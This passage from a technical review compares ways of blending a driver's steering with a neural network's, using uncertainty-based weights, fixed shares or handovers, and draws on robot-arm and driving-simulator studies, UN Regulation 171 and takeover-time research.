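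*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that assist with steering and speed for sustained periods while the driver remains responsible. In its original version, the driver must be able to override the steering assistance by steering, again with no more than 50 newtons of force. The system may stay active as long as the driver's input has priority, and it may let the driver make minor corrections, such as avoiding a pothole.

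A torque blend fits these rules fairly easily, because the designer can cap the assisting torque. An angle blend could meet the force limit and still fail to give the driver priority. The steering wheel might take hardly any force to turn, but if *w* is 0.05, the car barely responds. A manufacturer would probably have to add an override that raises *w* to 1 when the driver clearly steers against the network.

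Both regulations also limit the sideways jerk (the rate of change of sideways acceleration) that lane-keeping assistance can cause to an average of 5 metres per second cubed over half a second. Suppose the driver's and the network's commands differ by 0.005 per metre at 100 km/h. Moving the weight from 0 to 1 then changes the sideways acceleration by 3.9 metres per second squared. If the limit applied to the blend, this change would have to take about 0.8 seconds, which is a long time for a driver who needs control at once.

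Regulation 171 requires the system to tell the driver whether it is active or on standby, and to warn of failures and of limits it has detected. Its messages must also encourage the driver to understand what the system intends to do. The regulation doesn't require the system to show how much of the steering the driver controls. Manufacturers must also prevent rapid switching between active and standby, which a noisy variance could cause if the system used it to decide when to switch.

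The rules on keeping hands on the wheel are loosening. The original version of UN R171 requires a warning after 5 seconds of hands-free driving, or up to 10 if the driver is watching the road. Amendments that became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025) add provisions for manoeuvres that the system initiates and for skipping requests to hold the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024).

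In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed a further draft that would allow such manoeuvres with hands off the wheel on motorways and with hands on the wheel on all roads, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). ETSC, a European road-safety group, objects that a camera can check whether drivers are looking ahead but not whether they are ready to act. When the driver's hands are off the wheel, an angle blend also has no driver's command to average, so the controller would have to detect this and stop treating the wheel's angle as the driver's command.

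## Does a weight that follows uncertainty do better than a fixed weight?

Fixing *w* at 0.5 requires no measure of uncertainty, so the network runs once per frame instead of 10 or 100 times, and nobody has to check whether its variance reflects its uncertainty. The steering wheel also has the same effect every day, so a driver can get used to it.

A fixed weight is also easier to test. If the controller limits the network's command to 20 degrees either way, a fixed half share limits the network's contribution to 10 degrees. Under the variance rule, the network can contribute almost all 20 degrees at moments that depend on the camera image, and engineers also have to test what happens while the weight changes. A fixed half share also leaves the driver with half of the steering when the network is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low.

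### What a fixed weight costs

The drawback is that the network gets the same share on a clear motorway as in snow. Suppose its errors have a variance of 1 square degree on familiar roads, which make up 90 percent of frames, and 100 on unfamiliar ones. The driver's variance is 16 everywhere, and the two parties' errors are independent. The best fixed weight then depends only on the network's average variance, 10.9:

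$$w = \frac{10.9}{10.9+16} = 0.41$$

The table compares this weight with one that follows the minimum-variance formula on every frame. The figures are error variances in square degrees.

| | Familiar roads | Unfamiliar roads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1 | 100 | 10.9 |
| Driver alone | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Best fixed weight | 3.0 | 38 | 6.5 |
| Weight that follows the true variance | 0.9 | 13.8 | 2.2 |

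On average, a fixed weight does better than either the driver or the network alone, but it does worse than the network alone on familiar roads and worse than the driver alone on unfamiliar ones. A weight that follows the network's variance cuts the average error variance by two thirds.

However, this assumes that the controller has the network's true error variance. If it used the same two weights equally often but at moments unrelated to the network's errors, the average would be 9.9, which is worse than with the fixed weight. If the variance estimate is right on some frames and random on the rest, the varying weight performs as well as the fixed one when the estimate is right on about 45 percent of frames. Below that, the fixed weight does better.

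### A robot arm that learns from corrections

The most direct experimental comparison comes from robot arms. In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied how to train a robot's network by correcting it. The network controls the arm until a person sees a mistake and moves a hand controller. In the usual method, HG-DAgger, the person then has full control, while BlenDAgger blends the person's command with the network's. After each round, the team retrains the network on the corrected movements and tests how well it does the task alone.

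During a correction, the human weight is

$$w = 1 - f(S)\,f(C), \qquad f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(x-M-0.5)}}$$

*S* is the similarity between the directions of the two commands, from −1 to 1. *C* is the network's confidence, from 0 to 1, which falls as the current situation gets further from the training examples. *M* is how hard the person pushes, from 0 to 1. If the commands agree fully and the person pushes gently (*M* = 0.3), the person gets 36 percent of the control when *C* is 0.9 and 99 percent when *C* is 0.3. A full push gives the person almost all of the control, however confident the network is. The steering rule has no term for how hard the person pushes, so a driver can't overrule a confident network.

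The team tried several versions of the rule on a simulated coffee-making task. "Time to regain control" is the median time from the start of a correction until the arm's movement was within 20 percent of the person's command.

| Rule during corrections | Success, round 1 | Success, round 2 | Success, round 3 | Time to regain control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule | 8% | 15% | 27% | 0.20 s |
| Full rule without uncertainty | 0% | 14% | 16% | 0.28 s |
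| Uncertainty only | 8% | 9% | 23% | 0.33 s |
| Fixed half share | 3% | 13% | 15% | 1.15 s |
| Full human control (HG-DAgger) | 1% | 2% | 5% | 0.15 s |

In the third round, the full rule succeeded in 27 percent of attempts, compared with 16 percent without uncertainty and 15 percent with the fixed share. Experienced operators using the full rule had half of the control on average, which closely matches the fixed share, so any advantage over it should come from when they had control rather than how much they had.

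But the difference may be partly luck. In the second round, those three versions were within 2 points of one another. The team trained the full rule and HG-DAgger with three random seeds and every other version with only one. A success rate of 16 percent over 100 attempts has a margin of error of about 7 points. Smith and colleagues credit blending itself more than the particular rule. The results fit that view, since even the fixed half share did three times as well as full human control.

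The success rates also measure how well the retrained network performs alone. They show which rule produced the best training data, but a rule could do that without helping a person and a machine steer well together.

The times to regain control are more relevant to a driver. A car at 100 km/h travels 32 metres in 1.15 seconds and 6 metres in 0.20 seconds. With a fixed half share, the arm probably couldn't match the person's command until the network's command had moved closer to it. But uncertainty wasn't essential for a quick response. Removing it from the full rule added only 0.08 seconds, because the person also gained control by pushing harder or in a different direction.

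In other tests, the team compared the full rule only with full human control. On two tasks with a real robot arm, networks trained on blended corrections succeeded 50 and 70 percent of the time, compared with 15 and 40 percent for networks trained on corrections made under full human control. Fourteen novices finished tasks faster with blending and spent less time correcting the robot, but there was no clear difference in their workload.

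### When perception fails

Lee, Balachandran and colleagues (2026), in *SPIRIT*, tested a simpler rule on a flying robot. A robot arm hangs from a crane on a platform that propellers hold steady. A person operates it remotely through a second arm, which transmits forces to their hand, and wears a mixed-reality headset. A network finds objects such as valves by matching 3D sensor readings to a digital model of the site, and the automation pulls the arm towards them. The human weight is

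$$w = \begin{cases} 1/2 & \text{if } \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) \le \beta \\ 1 & \text{if } \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) > \beta \end{cases}$$

Here tr(*Σ*) is the total variance of the network's estimate of position and orientation, a measure the team took from the earlier system by Balachandran and colleagues. The threshold *β* is an upper limit on the values of tr(*Σ*) in normal operation. SPIRIT is therefore a fixed-weight controller that switches its guidance off when the network is too uncertain. While perception works and there are no false alarms, it behaves exactly like a controller with a fixed half share.

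Fifteen people with little or no experience of remote operation used SPIRIT to grasp a valve that they couldn't see directly. In one part of the study, perception worked normally, and the team compared SPIRIT with two versions that had no automated guidance. In the other, the team made perception fail and compared SPIRIT with fixed guidance that ignored uncertainty.

| | Success | Mean time | Mean force |
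|---|---|---|---|
| **Perception working** | | | |
| Video screen, no guidance | 87% | 160 s | 11.7 N |
| Headset and force feedback, no guidance | 93% | 149 s | 10.9 N |
| SPIRIT | 100% | 62 s | 11.7 N |
| **Perception failing** | | | |
| Fixed guidance | 40% | 335 s | 13.7 N |
| SPIRIT | 100% | 78 s | 10.9 N |

The differences in time were statistically significant in both parts, but the differences in force were significant only when perception failed. When perception worked, SPIRIT also had the lowest workload score (7.4, versus 11.6 and 11.7) and the highest usability score (71 out of 100, versus 51 and 53), although people used the most torque with it. Lee and colleagues report that SPIRIT was better on every measure when perception failed.

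The gap between 40 and 100 percent depends on how the team staged the failure. For SPIRIT, they added random noise to the sensor readings, the same kind of noise they had already used to check their uncertainty estimate. For the fixed guidance, they made the target shake by 10 centimetres ten times a second, because a real failure might have broken the robot. Lee and colleagues argue that a real failure could have been even worse for the fixed guidance. It could also have been harder for SPIRIT to detect. If the network had placed the valve 10 centimetres too far left with low variance, SPIRIT would have kept pulling the arm to the wrong place, as fixed guidance would.

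A false alarm lengthens a 62-second task to about 149 seconds, adding 87, and a missed failure lengthens it to about 335, adding 273. Judged roughly by added time, a missed failure is about three times as bad as a false alarm, so a cautious threshold makes sense for this robot. The balance could be different in a car, where a false alarm may hand all of the steering to a driver who isn't paying attention. SPIRIT assumes that the person can do the task unaided.

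SPIRIT's operators could also see the current weight and the network's uncertainty in the headset, and could change the weight with a foot pedal. They rated the headset 6.8 out of 8 and the force feedback 6.3 for helping them understand shifts in authority. The study didn't test the weighting rule without these aids, so the aids may have contributed to the rule's success.

Other studies of uncertainty-based sharing are less useful here because they used different baselines. Owan and colleagues found that their robot tolerated hole-position errors more than five times as large as full automation could, but they didn't test a fixed share. Zeestraten and colleagues compared their blend with manual control and a haptic version. In *A General Arbitration Model for Robust Human-Robot Shared Control*, Li, Bowman and Zhang (2020) combined several sources of uncertainty in a remotely operated robot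 and reported that their rule was more effective and friendlier than existing ones. That result supports using more than one source of uncertainty, but it doesn't directly test a variable weight against a fixed one.

### Adapting without uncertainty

A weight can also adapt to something other than uncertainty. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, compared three rules for correcting a robot arm while a pretrained vision-language-action model controlled it. All three left the model in charge until the person moved a gamepad's controls. The equal blend then set *w* to 0.5, and full takeover set it to 1. The agreement rule used the angle *θ* between the two commands:

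$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,6\cos\theta}}$$

Under this rule, the person's share is 0.2 percent when the commands point the same way, 50 percent when they are at right angles and 99.8 percent when they are opposite. None of the three rules uses uncertainty.

Fourteen people tried two tasks in simulation, and 13 of them tried two more with a real arm. They didn't know which rule was active. Workload is scored from 0 to 100.

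| | Success, simulation | Success, real arm | Workload, simulation | Workload, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | | |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 49.0 | 53.8 |
| Equal blend | 44.0% | 64.3% | 53.1 | 38.5 |
| Agreement rule | 75.0% | 67.2% | 31.1 | 41.2 |
| Full takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 32.2 | 36.2 |

In simulation, the fixed half share was no better than a person working alone. Zhou and colleagues suggest that its high workload came from one task, which required people to keep moving the arm in the opposite direction to the model. Equal and opposite commands cancel out in an equal blend, and a person already pushing the gamepad's stick all the way can't push any harder. A driver with half of the steering can usually still turn the wheel further.

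On the real arm, the equal blend and the agreement rule did almost equally well. The study's significance tests compared each rule only with the person working alone, so the ranking of the three rules is uncertain. The agreement rule got 7 of 14 first-place preference votes in simulation but only 3 of 13 on the real arm, where takeover got 6 and the equal blend 4.

The choice of rule made less difference for skilled operators. In a broader set of simulated tasks, an expert succeeded 93 to 97 percent of the time with all three rules. A man with quadriplegia and long experience of controlling robots preferred to work without the model. With the real arm, he rated his workload at 27.5 when working alone and between 36.7 and 44.2 with the three rules, although his success rate was the same.

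The simulation results show that a variable weight can beat a fixed one without measuring uncertainty. The agreement rule also reduces the lock-out that occurs under the variance rule, because a person gains control by opposing a confident model. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their system can still fail when the model is confidently wrong, because the person has to notice the mistake and act.

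### Driving simulators

No published study in a simulator or a real car appears to have compared a fixed weight with one that follows a steering network's variance. Simulator studies have compared fixed and variable steering assistance, but the variable weight followed the driver's state or the risk of leaving the lane.

In the two forearm-muscle studies, the guidance adapted to the driver's grip. In *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior*, the fixed guidance had a quarter of the strength needed for an automated lane change, while the adaptive guidance started at full strength and weakened as the driver gripped tighter. Drivers used about 7 percent of their maximum grip on average, so the adaptive guidance ran at about 93 percent of full strength, nearly four times as strong as the fixed guidance. Its advantages may have come from this greater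 strength rather than from adapting.

The advantages of adaptive guidance were also uneven. Drivers used less torque with it and preferred it, but the type of guidance had no significant effect on their overall workload ratings. After the first lane change, distracted drivers were closer to the centre of the lane with adaptive guidance than with fixed guidance (0.32 versus 0.36 metres), but attentive drivers were slightly farther from it (0.37 versus 0.35 metres).

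*Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* describes a fairer comparison because its test included two fixed strengths of guidance. The adaptive guidance did better, but the team didn't find that drivers and the system adapted to each other, and most of the participants were men.

Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019), in *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority*, adapted the strength of the guidance to risk. They describe a trade-off in choosing a fixed strength. Strong guidance keeps the car more accurately in its lane, but drivers often accept any position that is good enough, and then have to push against the guidance. Weak guidance is more pleasant but helps less. Their controller tripled the stiffness of the guidance as the time until the car would cross the edge of the lane fell from 2 seconds to zero.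 One version stiffened the wheel in both directions, and another only towards the danger.

Fourteen people drove at 86 km/h on wide and narrow roads with weak fixed guidance, strong fixed guidance and two versions of adaptive guidance. On the narrow road, both adaptive versions produced significantly less conflict between the driver's torque and the automation's than strong fixed guidance did. Safety margins didn't differ significantly between the controllers on either road. Zwaan and colleagues take these results as a sign that adaptation can reduce conflict while keeping the benefits of strong guidance. But weak fixed guidance had similar margins too, so the experiment doesn't show that adapting the strength is better than fixing it at a low level. The adaptive torque also changed abruptly at times because the measure of risk was erratic.

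Risk can also shift control toward the driver. *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation* (Huang, Lv and colleagues, 2021, a different team from CARPAL's) presents a controller for automation that has begun to work badly. The controller predicts where the automation's command would take the car in half a second. If that position is too close to the edge of the safe area or to another vehicle, it shifts authority from the automation to the driver. Zwaan and colleagues' design instead strengthens the automation when it detects risk. It assumes that the driver is making the mistake, while Huang and Lv's design assumes that the automation is.

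Like the variance rule, the controller by Huang and colleagues gives the driver more control when the automation seems unreliable. But it could also detect errors that the network makes confidently. If the network followed a line of tar off the road with almost no variance, the car's predicted position would still be outside the safe area. Unlike the variance rule, the controller would need other sensors to locate the edge of the road correctly. Huang and colleagues report that their method compensated effectively for degraded automation in tests of several driving scenarios.

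### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive steering experiment would use the same network, drivers and roads with at least five controllers:

- the variance rule, with the driver's weight capped at 1
- a fixed weight equal to the average weight under the variance rule
- the fixed weight that gave the smallest errors on separate practice roads
- a replay of weights recorded on a different stretch of road
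- a fixed weight that rises when the driver steers hard against the network

Matching the average weight would avoid the problem in the grip study, where the adaptive guidance was also much stronger. The replay would change the weight as often and as far as the variance rule does, but at moments unrelated to the network's uncertainty. If the variance rule did no better than the replay, the network's variance would be of no use for steering. Including the last controller would test whether the driver's effort is a good enough signal. The quick responses in BlenDAgger suggest it might be.

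The roads should include familiar stretches, real changes such as snow, and misleading markings that the network follows with low variance. The variance rule would probably do best in the snow, and a fixed weight would probably do better on the misleading markings, so the result would depend on how common each is in real driving. Some drivers should be distracted, because the variance rule gives them the most control when the network is uncertain. The engineers would have to choose *κ* beforehand on other roads, and measure lane departures, steering effort, and how long the car takes to follow a correction.

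Such an experiment would have to be large. If the car left its lane in 10 percent of critical events with a fixed weight and 5 percent with the variance rule, the experiment would need about 430 events per controller to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. An experiment with fifteen drivers and one event per driver could reliably detect only a very large difference, like the one between 40 and 100 percent in the SPIRIT study.

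## Is blending better than handing control over?

A controller could also use the variance to decide when to hand over control. The network steers alone until its variance crosses a threshold, and the car then prompts the driver to take over. The human weight *w* stays at 0 until the driver steers, brakes or presses a button, and then goes to 1. SAFe-Copilot's requests for human input have a similar trigger. In a handover, the driver gets control only after responding, whereas the step rule would give the driver all of the steering at the threshold, even if the driver wasn't ready.

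### Nine seconds of rising uncertainty

Suppose a car drives into thickening snow at 100 km/h, and the network's variance starts at 1 square degree and doubles every two seconds. The blending controller uses Amini and colleagues' rule with a cap, *w* = min(1, Var/16). The handover controller alerts the driver when the variance reaches 8, and the driver responds 2.7 seconds later, which is about average in experiments.

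| Second | Variance | Driver's share, blending | Who steers, handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.06 | Network |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.09 | Network |
| 2 | 2 | 0.13 | Network |
| 3 | 2.8 | 0.18 | Network |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 | Network |
| 5 | 5.7 | 0.35 | Network |
| 6 | 8 | 0.50 | Network, and the request sounds |
| 7 | 11 | 0.71 | Network |
| 8 | 16 | 1 | Network |
| 9 | 23 | 1 | Driver, since 8.7 seconds |

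With blending, no signal tells the driver that control is changing. A 10-degree turn of the steering wheel adds 0.6 degrees to the car's steering at the start, 5 degrees after six seconds and all 10 after eight. The driver has to notice this growing effect, or see the snow and work out how it affects the network. With a handover, the driver has to notice only one sound, but must then look up, understand the road and start steering within a few seconds.

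An alert driver is better off with blending here, because they already have half of the steering by the time the handover controller would sound its request. With handover, the network steers alone while its variance climbs from 8 to 20. A driver looking at a phone is worse off with blending, because the network's share of the steering falls to zero after eight seconds even if they haven't looked up.

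Lowering the handover threshold to 4 would trigger the request two seconds earlier but cause more false alarms, because with 10 dropout passes, a true variance of 3 would often produce estimates above 4. The example also makes both controllers look better because the snow thickens gradually. If the car came out of a tunnel into heavy snow, the variance might jump within a few frames, and the request would come when the network was already unreliable.

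Kumari, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic AI controller that can drive with confidence*, built a handover controller of this kind in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Their Bayesian network turns lidar distances into a steering value. It learned from a conventional controller on one track, then completed a 7-kilometre lap of a similar track without help. On two tracks with tighter bends, manual control took over at some hairpins.

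The trigger for a handover is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. Manual control begins when it stays above 3 percent for a tenth of a second, and ends when it stays within 3 percent for equally long. The limit on the standard deviation therefore varies with the bend, from 0.3 degrees when the mean steering angle is 10 degrees to 0.03 degrees when it is 1 degree. On a straight road the mean is near zero, so trivial differences can produce a huge percentage. The variance doesn't have this problem because it isn't divided by the mean.

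Kumari and colleagues don't report how quickly or how well the person took over. Their rule could also return control to the network after a tenth of a second, before most drivers would have touched the wheel.

### How long does a takeover take?

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, and a car at 100 km/h travels 76 metres in that time. Averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown.

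The next table shows how the average changed when experimenters varied one condition at a time.

| Change | Effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Device in the driver's hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with free hands | +0.29 s |
| A request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
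| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and the type of signal come from five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect. Drivers with more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their posture, so a slow takeover isn't necessarily bad. Some of the fastest responses involved dangerously hard braking or steering.

These averages probably make takeovers look easier than they are. They leave out drivers who never responded, and only five of the experiments used a real car. They also don't show how long the slowest drivers took. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times typically have a long tail. In one experiment they list, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation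 of 1.79. If the times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for response times, about 5 percent of those drivers would take more than 7 seconds and 1 percent more than 9.6.

Experimenters usually choose the warning time in advance. In simulator studies, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) used 7 seconds, and *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) used 4, 8 or 12 seconds. Liang and colleagues argue that no fixed time suits everyone, and propose setting it by adding a buffer to each driver's predicted takeover time. If the warning comes too early, drivers may dismiss it as a false alarm.

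A variance-triggered handover can't guarantee any particular warning time, because the variance doesn't show how many seconds remain before the network fails.

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers on ordinary roads by 364 drivers using driver assistance that they were supposed to supervise. They analyzed 6,206 of these, all during lane keeping or car following. When drivers took over by braking or steering, they started before the system disengaged in 65.6 percent of cases. Trading control on the road therefore often includes a short period in which the driver and the system both act.

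In 2,031 of the events, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 percent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the transfer than in the five seconds before. This shows that the danger can keep growing after the driver takes control, but not that the takeover made things worse, since a closing gap keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect. The recordings include only drivers who took over, and this part of the analysis concerns braking rather than steering.

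### The debate between sharing and trading

De Winter and two colleagues had argued about shared and traded control in front of their students for a decade when they wrote their 2022 paper. The paper opens with six pitfalls of automation, which researchers have studied mostly in traded control. The last column of this table applies the pitfalls to the variance rule, which the paper doesn't discuss.

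| Pitfall | What happens | How the variance rule could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of situation or mode awareness | The driver misses a hazard or misjudges what the automation is doing | The driver's share changes without a signal |
| Deskilling | Manual skill fades without practice | The driver rarely has full control on familiar roads |
| Unbalanced workload | Long idle periods end in sudden demands | The share jumps when the network becomes uncertain |
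| Behavioural adaptation | The driver uses up the safety benefit, for example by speeding | The car feels safe while the variance is low |
| Misuse | The driver trusts the automation too much | Good steering on most days encourages inattention |
| Disuse | The driver switches off useful automation | The wheel's changing effect is annoying |

The evidence for these pitfalls is uneven. For instance, experiments on deskilling are scarce because they would require one group to give up automation for a long time while another group kept using it.

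Abbink argues that haptic shared control avoids most of the pitfalls. The driver keeps hold of the wheel, feels what the automation is about to do, and can correct it without switching it off. In a simulator study he cites, the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers with haptic guidance stayed on the road, while all those who had handed over the steering drove off it. Abbink accepts that trading control works in aviation, but pilots have extensive training and usually more time to respond than drivers do.

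De Winter replies that haptic guidance hardly improves on manual driving. In one simulator study, it reduced the average distance from the centre of a narrow lane from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres, but drivers also drove faster, at 113 km/h instead of 106. He considers a complete sensor failure just before a curve too rare to decide whether blending is better.

He also uses the emergency-steering experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99 percent of them and into oncoming traffic in the rest. He expects 10 collisions if the automation takes over completely, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance.

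Neither argument applies easily to variance weighting. Abbink's depends on forces that the driver can feel, which a blend of steering angles doesn't provide unless a motor in the steering wheel produces them. The silent failure is also weak evidence about a handover triggered by variance, which at least includes a request to take over if the variance rises. De Winter's estimate is for automation taking control from the driver, while a variance-triggered handover gives control to the driver, so his figures are better evidence for emergency steering systems than for asking a distracted person to take over.

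Petermeijer proposes a common ground in which the best approach depends on how complex the surroundings are. In simple ones, such as a motorway, automation rarely fails and can give plenty of warning, so trading control works best. When the paper appeared, Mercedes-Benz's system was limited to certain motorway sections and 60 km/h so that it could give 10 seconds' notice. In moderately complex surroundings, nobody knows in advance how much time the driver will have, so sharing control is better because the driver can correct errors immediately. In the most complex ones, such as a crowded city centre, the driver should steer alone. Petermeijer calls this ordering a hypothesis that still needs testing.

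The variance rule follows roughly the same order. The network steers almost alone at low variance, the network and driver share the steering at medium variance, and the driver has full control at high variance. But variance reflects how unfamiliar a scene is to the network, and an unfamiliar scene can be simple. A complex junction that appears often in the training data may have low variance, so the network would keep most of the steering where Petermeijer would have the driver share it. The rule also lacks the early warning that makes trading acceptable on simple roads.

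### Side-by-side tests

Few experiments compare sharing and trading directly. In the debate, Petermeijer describes one on a test track, where the same automation guided a car uncomfortably close to a parked one in both conditions. With trading, drivers took over, which switched the automation off, while with haptic sharing they steered away against a torque on the wheel. They preferred sharing, although both responses can be annoying.

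*SAE Level-3 Automation* (van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of completing a handover in a motion simulator. Thirty people played Angry Birds while the car drove itself at 100 km/h. A stationary vehicle then appeared in their lane, and they had 5 or 7 seconds after the takeover request to steer around it. In the traded version, the automation switched off as soon as the driver responded, while in the shared version it kept guiding the steering wheel with a weaker torque. *Highly Automated Driving* (van Dintel, 2019) describes the experiment in full.

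Drivers responded equally fast in both versions, as expected, because the versions differed only after the response. With haptic guidance, they followed a more consistent path, steered clear of a collision earlier and had lower peak sideways acceleration, but they left less room when passing the obstacle. The guidance always followed a 4-second lane change, but drivers had only 3 seconds left after taking 2 seconds to respond to a 5-second warning. Drivers who wanted to swerve faster had to push against the guidance.

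The 600 takeovers included four collisions with trading and one with guidance, a difference too small to rule out chance. A logging error shortened 45 of the 150 warnings that should have lasted 7 seconds in the traded version, so van Dintel analysed those takeovers with the 5-second ones.

The result supports helping drivers after a handover, but the variance rule would not provide that help. At high variance, the rule sets the network's share to zero, and the network's command may be poor as well. The simulated guidance still had the lane positions after the request, but a car that hands over because its steering network's variance is high would need a second source of guidance to get the same benefit.

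Provan and Sohége (2018), in *Comparison of Control and Cooperation Frameworks for Blended Autonomy*, compared sharing and switching in a simulation at University College Cork. A car made a double lane change under two computer controllers, one of which stood in for the driver. They tested four arrangements:

- **Leader-follower:** the driver and the automation take turns, steering for a second each.
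- **Oracle switching:** the driver steers unless a program that has the correct path and the obstacles predicts a deviation of more than 0.2 metres or a collision.
- **Driver-dominant blending:** *w* = 1 − *ε*, where *ε* is the predicted distance from the correct path.
- **Automation-dominant blending:** *w* = *ε*.

When the simulated driver did nothing, leader-follower control and automation-dominant blending still followed the path well, while the other two did badly. When the driver steered towards an obstacle, automation-dominant blending gave the best control. No arrangement caused a crash in either test. Automation-dominant blending also performed best under most delays, but a delay in the final steering command was catastrophic for all four.

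Automation-dominant blending resembles the variance rule, because the driver's share starts near zero and grows as the car does worse. But *ε* is the distance from a known correct path, which a steering network doesn't have on an unfamiliar road. The automation in the simulation was also accurate, apart from the delays and noise the team added, so giving it more control was bound to help. Switching didn't involve a request or a driver who needed time to look up, so the simulation didn't test handover. BlenDAgger's advantage over full human takeover doesn't settle the question either, because it came from training robots.

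### Who is responsible?

A handover leaves a fairly clear record, which can be checked after a crash, of when the request sounded, when the driver responded and who was steering. People could still dispute whether the request came too late, for example. Although Wang and Zhou's recordings suggest that the driver and the system often steer at the same time for a moment, only one of them is steering for most of the drive.

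Blending can produce a command that neither party gave. If one party swerves left and the other swerves right, the average can steer the car straight into an obstacle. To find the cause, investigators would need a record of both commands and the blending weight, and would need to calculate where each command would have taken the car. If either command alone would have been safe, the averaging rule would be the cause, and the company that chose it would be at fault.

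Abbink argues that drivers should share control while the law holds them responsible for the automation's failures, and that trading control is best once manufacturers accept responsibility. The variance rule fits this principle badly, because when the network's variance is low, a driver may have only 5 percent of the steering and still be legally responsible for the car. The public may also blame the driver despite this limited control. In a survey Abbink cites, people blamed the driver, rather than the manufacturer or the legislator, for a crash after a sudden automation failure that the driver could in principle have prevented.

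### Long drives and drivers who don't respond

Neither design gives the driver much to do on a clear road. Haptic guidance at least requires hands on the wheel, but Petermeijer warns that drivers may hold it while thinking about something else, and finds little evidence that holding it keeps them attentive. The variance rule gives drivers even less reason to pay attention, because when their share of the steering is 0.06, turning the wheel has almost no effect and they may stop trying.

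The experiments are too short to show what happens after months of use. In van Dintel's simulator, an obstacle appeared every 90 to 120 seconds, and the session lasted about an hour. People respond about one second faster in their second takeover than in their first, so a driver's first takeover after months of trouble-free driving would probably take longer than these averages.

If the driver doesn't respond to a handover request, the controller can detect this and slow or stop the car. In the simulation by Michelmore and colleagues, the car braked while it called for help, so it didn't depend on a quick response. A variance-weighted blend has no such check. In the snow example, the driver has full control of the steering after eight seconds, even if they are asleep.

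An engineer could combine the two designs by keeping *w* at or below one half until the driver's grip or gaze shows that they are ready, and slowing the car in the meantime. The network would then keep some of the steering when its variance is high, which is risky but may be better than leaving nobody in control. Suppose a bend needs 5 degrees, the network's uncertain average is 6, and the controller treats a released steering wheel as a command of 0. The car steers 3 degrees with *w* at one half and goes straight with *w* at 1. Ignoring the released wheel altogether would give 6 degrees, which is closer to the 5 needed.
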